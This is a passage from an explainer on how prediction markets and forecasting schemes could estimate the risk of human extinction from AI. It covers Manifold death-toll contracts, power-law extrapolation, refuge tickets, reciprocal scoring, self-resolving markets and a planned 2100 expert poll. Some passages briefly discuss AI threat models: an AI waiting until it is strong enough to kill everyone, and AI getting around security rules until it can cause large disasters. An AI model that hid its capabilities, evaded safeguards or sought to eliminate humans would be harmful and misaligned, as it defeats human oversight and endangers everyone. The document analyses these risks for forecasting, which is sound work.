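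For smaller disasters, AIRO counts damage as well as deaths. An AI failure that caused $220 billion of damage would meet the threshold of 100,000 deaths even if it killed hardly anyone. The human panel's question about smaller disasters also combines deaths and damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. That is far above the 2% chance given for the death of a tenth of humanity, but we can't tell how much of the 62% reflects expected deaths rather than damage.

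Scrooge McDuck, the Manifold user who compared extinction prices to opinion polls, created a series of contracts that depend only on the number of deaths. Each is on whether a single AI disaster will kill at least a certain number of people before 2040. *The curve of AI death* presents the series as a substitute for contracts on extinction. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* lists the prices from April 2025.

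| Deaths, at least | YES price |
|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 29% |
| 1 million | 25% |
| 10 million | 18% |
| 100 million | 16% |
| 1 billion | 7% |

The AI must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poorly judged. If it was correctly following orders from someone entitled to give them, the deaths don't count. A commenter asked whether deaths would count if a laboratory used AI to design a pathogen that then started a pandemic. McDuck hadn't decided, but said it would depend partly on how much the staff were to blame. The answer matters because a pandemic is one of the likelier ways for AI to kill millions of people and leave survivors.

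The contracts also attract little trading. The one on 10 million deaths had nine traders, so one person with a strong opinion could have changed the shape of the curve.

### From a million deaths to everyone

McDuck expects deaths from AI to follow a power law, as deaths from plagues and wars do. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in the death toll divides the probability by the same number:

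P(at least *x* deaths) = *C* × *x*^(−α)

*C* is a constant, and the exponent α (alpha) controls how fast the probability falls. If α is 1, a disaster ten times as large is a tenth as likely. If α is 0.5, it is about a third as likely. (The rule breaks down for small disasters that are almost certain to happen, because no probability can be above 100%.)

We can estimate α from two of McDuck's contracts. The price falls from 25% for a million deaths to 7% for a billion, so a disaster a thousand times as large is 3.6 times less likely. That makes α about 0.184. Killing everyone would mean about 8.3 billion deaths, or 8.3 times as many as in the largest contract. Extending the curve that far gives a 4.7% chance of extinction before 2040.

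The next table shows what happens if we keep one of the two prices and change the exponent.

| Exponent α | Chance of extinction, starting from 25% for a million deaths | Chance of extinction, starting from 7% for a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.184 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.27% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.84% |

If we extrapolate from the price of a contract on a million deaths, the highest estimate of extinction risk is more than 3,000 times the lowest. If we start from a billion deaths, the highest is only about seven times the lowest, but the starting price is less reliable. A disaster that kills one person in eight could easily destroy the exchange or ruin the currency, so traders have less reason to pay what they believe the contract is worth than they would with a contract on a million deaths.

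The prices imply a different exponent at each step between neighbouring contracts, from 0.05 to 0.36. Other disasters don't help much in choosing a value. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) reports that for wars and earthquakes, the power law puts most of the expected harm in events that kill most people on Earth. That requires an exponent below 1, but there is no obvious reason for AI to have the same exponent as earthquakes.

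### Why extinction might not be on the curve

A power law gives practically the same probability to a disaster that kills everyone as to one that leaves 5,000 survivors, because both death tolls round to 8.3 billion. But humanity might recover from the second. If the last few thousand people are hard to kill, extrapolating from the power law overestimates the risk of extinction.

It could also be far too low. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5%, and a commenter there, apparently Yudkowsky, wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. An AI that wanted humans out of its way would have little reason to stop at 5%, and one too weak to win might wait until it was stronger. Another user asked him what would make an AI go from killing no one to killing everyone. McDuck thinks the arguments for such a jump are too speculative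 to justify abandoning the power law.

If Yudkowsky is right, the prices of the smaller contracts can't reveal the danger. A trader might see a 3% chance that AI kills at least a billion people but leaves survivors, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone, which gives the contract on a billion deaths a 13% chance of coming true. But they can't collect if everyone dies, so if they would otherwise save the money, they break even at a price of 3.3% (3% divided by the 90% chance that not everyone dies). Someone who extended the curve from that price would miss nearly all of the risk that worries this trader.

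The absence of small disasters might not be reassuring either. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests that strict security rules could prevent notable incidents until AI systems are capable enough to get around them and cause large disasters. But some of the institute's human forecasters expect smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity dies. If either is right, we can't simply infer the risk of a large disaster from the number of small ones.

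Manifold also has a contract on whether smaller AI disasters would come at least a year before one that kills a billion people. It stood at 87%, with five traders. The contract resolves only if the billion people die, and a commenter doubted that Manifold would survive such a disaster. The commenter proposed asking instead whether AI will kill at least 100 people in a dramatic disaster before it can do all the main kinds of scientific work. People could settle that question whether or not the larger disaster came.

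### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson, the economist who objected to Yudkowsky's gold bets, suggested trading something that becomes more valuable as disaster approaches. In *Refuge Markets*, he proposes selling tickets to a refuge, a shelter that could keep people alive through a disaster such as nuclear war. Each ticket reserves a place in the refuge on a specific date. The organisers would auction the tickets years ahead, and people could then trade them in a subsidised market.

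If war begins to look likely, more people will want a place in a refuge, and anyone who bought a ticket early can use it or sell it at a profit. The price of a YES share on extinction collapses if every trader reasons ahead, because nobody wants to be the last buyer. A refuge ticket avoids this problem because its last buyer wants to use it.

Hanson would also sell tickets to a holiday resort, and some tickets to both the resort and the refuge would be valid only if a particular event had just happened, such as the US and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. Suppose the event has a 2% chance of happening and a stay at the resort is worth $200. A resort ticket valid only after the event should cost $4. If the matching refuge ticket costs $40, buyers value a place in the refuge after the event at $2,000. If they value their lives at $1 million and wouldn't otherwise pay to sleep in a bunker,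 they must think the refuge has a 0.2% chance of saving them.

The resort tickets serve as a comparison, because refuge tickets could become more expensive for reasons unrelated to war. *Compare Refuge, Resort* lists interest rates, general wealth and the local economy, which should affect both kinds of ticket similarly. A trading program could therefore exchange one kind for the other, and the exchange rate would show how much more people wanted the refuge. This doesn't solve other problems, such as a shortage of refuge places or the risk that ticket holders arrive too late or that staff won't let them in.

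For extinction from AI, the main difficulty is that the ticket price also depends on the chance that the refuge helps. Someone who sees a 20% risk of disaster and a 1% chance that a refuge would save them has the same reason to buy as someone who sees a 1% risk and a 20% chance of rescue. If an AI could find and kill the people in the refuge, the ticket would be worthless even to someone who was sure the AI was coming.

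*Futarchy xrisks and near misses* defends the tickets by arguing that many of these disasters would leave survivors or, like a nuclear winter, take time to kill everyone. Its larger concern is that a market does little to discipline people who greatly overestimate the risk. Someone who buys a refuge ticket every year and never needs it can think of the cost as insurance, as Cowen suggests for put options, and may never conclude that they were wrong.

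### Predicting what other forecasters will say

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides forecasters into two groups and pays people in one group for predicting the median forecast of the other. The organiser can pay them as soon as everyone has answered, so they needn't worry that extinction will prevent payment or that their money will be locked up. If they believe the other group is well informed and honest, their best guess at its answer should be close to their best guess at the truth.

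The Forecasting Research Institute used this method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, and most of the others were experts on particular risks. Participants gave their own probabilities for extinction and other disasters, and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. For questions about the distant future, the organisers could score the predictions of the two groups' answers straight away.

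The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A participant who predicted both numbers would have earned a perfect score, although at least one of them must be wrong. There is some evidence that people who predict other forecasters well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but we don't know whether this extends to forecasts for 2100.

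The method also discourages dissent. A pessimist who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group to say 1% scores best by predicting 1%. The tournament asked separately for people's own beliefs, so the pessimist could report 20% there, but the reciprocal score didn't reward that answer.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays forecasters for agreeing with someone who knows more than they do. It works like this:

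1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they know themselves and enters a probability.
2. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market ends. The chance might be 10% each time.
3. When the market ends, the last forecast takes the place of the real outcome.
4. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone before them gains or loses money depending on whether their forecast was a better match for the last one than the forecast just before theirs.

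If *g* is someone's forecast and *f* is the last one, the score is

*f* ln(*g*) + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *g*)

This is the negative cross-entropy. It is the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, averaged over the two outcomes as if *f* were the true probability. The payment is the forecaster's score minus the previous forecaster's.

Suppose a point is worth $100 and Ana raises the forecast from 5% to 10%. She earns $3.56 if the last forecast is 12% and loses $2.42 if it is 4%.

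Ana's expected payment is highest if she enters the number she expects the last forecast to be. If the people after her are honest and learn from her forecast, the last of them will know what she knows and more. She can't predict which way the extra information will move the last forecast, so she expects it to equal her own probability.

A forecaster might still try to mislead later forecasters with a false forecast. This is harder if many people with their own information forecast after her, because her forecast then has little effect on the final one. The last few forecasters have too few people after them for this protection to work, so they get a flat fee. Because the market stops at random, nobody knows in advance who they will be. If the market has a 10% chance of stopping after each forecast and the last five forecasters get the flat fee, each forecaster has a 59% chance of being paid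 based on their forecast.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each forecaster if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that there are enough informed forecasters, all of them perfectly rational and interested only in their expected payment. It also assumes that, given the true answer, what one forecaster knows is independent of what the others know. Finally, the forecasters must have a common prior, meaning that they would all give the same probability if they had the same information. Brown and McCormick (2026) conclude in *Carroll Mechanisms* that such a market can't be truthful without a common prior.

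Forecasters of extinction from AI are unlikely to meet these conditions. Many of them have read the same essays, so their information isn't independent. Grilo and Colbourn could discuss their reasons in public and still disagree enormously about the risk, which suggests that they started with different beliefs about it.

When forecasters don't share a common prior, they can lose money by reporting honestly. Suppose the forecast stands at 2%, and a pessimist who believes the probability is 20% expects the forecast to end at 2% whatever she enters. If it does, she loses $15.28 by entering 20% and nothing by repeating the 2%.

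If everyone repeats the previous number, nobody improves on it, so all of these payments are zero. Simpler schemes are worse, because people can earn the full reward by agreeing on any number. But a pessimist who expects to lose $15 will prefer zero, so the market could stay at 2% even if most forecasters privately believed something higher. No later event would correct the price, because payouts never depend on the real outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that few experiments have tested schemes that pay people for agreement, and that the results are mixed.

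### Asking the experts of 2100

The Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* leaves the judgement to people who will know how things turned out. Its creator plans to hold a poll in 2100 of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals, superintelligences and anyone else who could reasonably be called an expert. They will say what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing human extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. If the creator is dead by then, whoever is in charge of settling the market is supposed to run the poll.

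If the contract pays according to their answer, and the answer is 30%, a YES share will be worth 0.30 and a NO share 0.70. Both sides can collect only if humanity survives, so the contract doesn't favour NO as an ordinary extinction contract does. The price was 38% in September 2025, but it deserves little weight because only 17 people had traded and they would have to wait 75 years for their mana.

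The poll is also biased because it includes only survivors. Suppose that in 2023 safe AI was equally likely to be hard to build, with a 60% risk of extinction, or easy to build, with a 2% risk. The correct estimate was then 31%. In 100 histories that start this way, humanity survives in 69, 20 of them hard cases and 49 easy. If the experts in each surviving history work out whether safe AI was hard or easy to build and answer 60% or 2% accordingly, their average answer is 19%. Traders who understood this would set the price at 19%, even though they believed the risk was 31%.

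The question asks the experts to consider only what people knew in 2023, and doing so could avoid the bias. One commenter still expects their hindsight bias to be "enormous". Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without much hindsight bias. The first commenter also pointed out that if advanced AI would certainly kill everyone, the only experts left to poll would live in a world that never built it.

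A shorter wait would reduce the bias. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. For example, a contract could pay in 2029 based on Metaculus's forecast at the time for extinction by 2100. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of extinction before the contract settles is only about 3%. But the contract could be no more accurate than the forecast it pays on, and traders could enter false forecasts to help their own bets, much as people on Polymarket pushed up the price of a contract on Jesus Christ's return.

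The last table compares these substitutes.

| Method | What it pays on | When it pays | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts on smaller disasters | Deaths or damage that most people survive | After the disaster, or at the deadline | Leaves out disasters that kill everyone, and the extrapolation depends on a guess about the exponent |
| Refuge tickets | A place in a shelter, or its resale price | As danger approaches | Too low if a refuge wouldn't help |
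| Reciprocal scoring | Predicting another group's median | Once both groups have answered | Pulls answers towards the expected consensus |
| Self-resolving market | Bringing the forecast closer to the last one | When the market stops at random | Pulls answers towards the expected last forecast if people have different priors |
| Expert verdict in 2100 | What later experts think the risk was | In 2100 | Too low, because only survivors answer, and distorted by lock-up |
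| Contract on a later forecast | What forecasters say in a few years | On the chosen date | Repeats the later forecasters' biases and invites manipulation |
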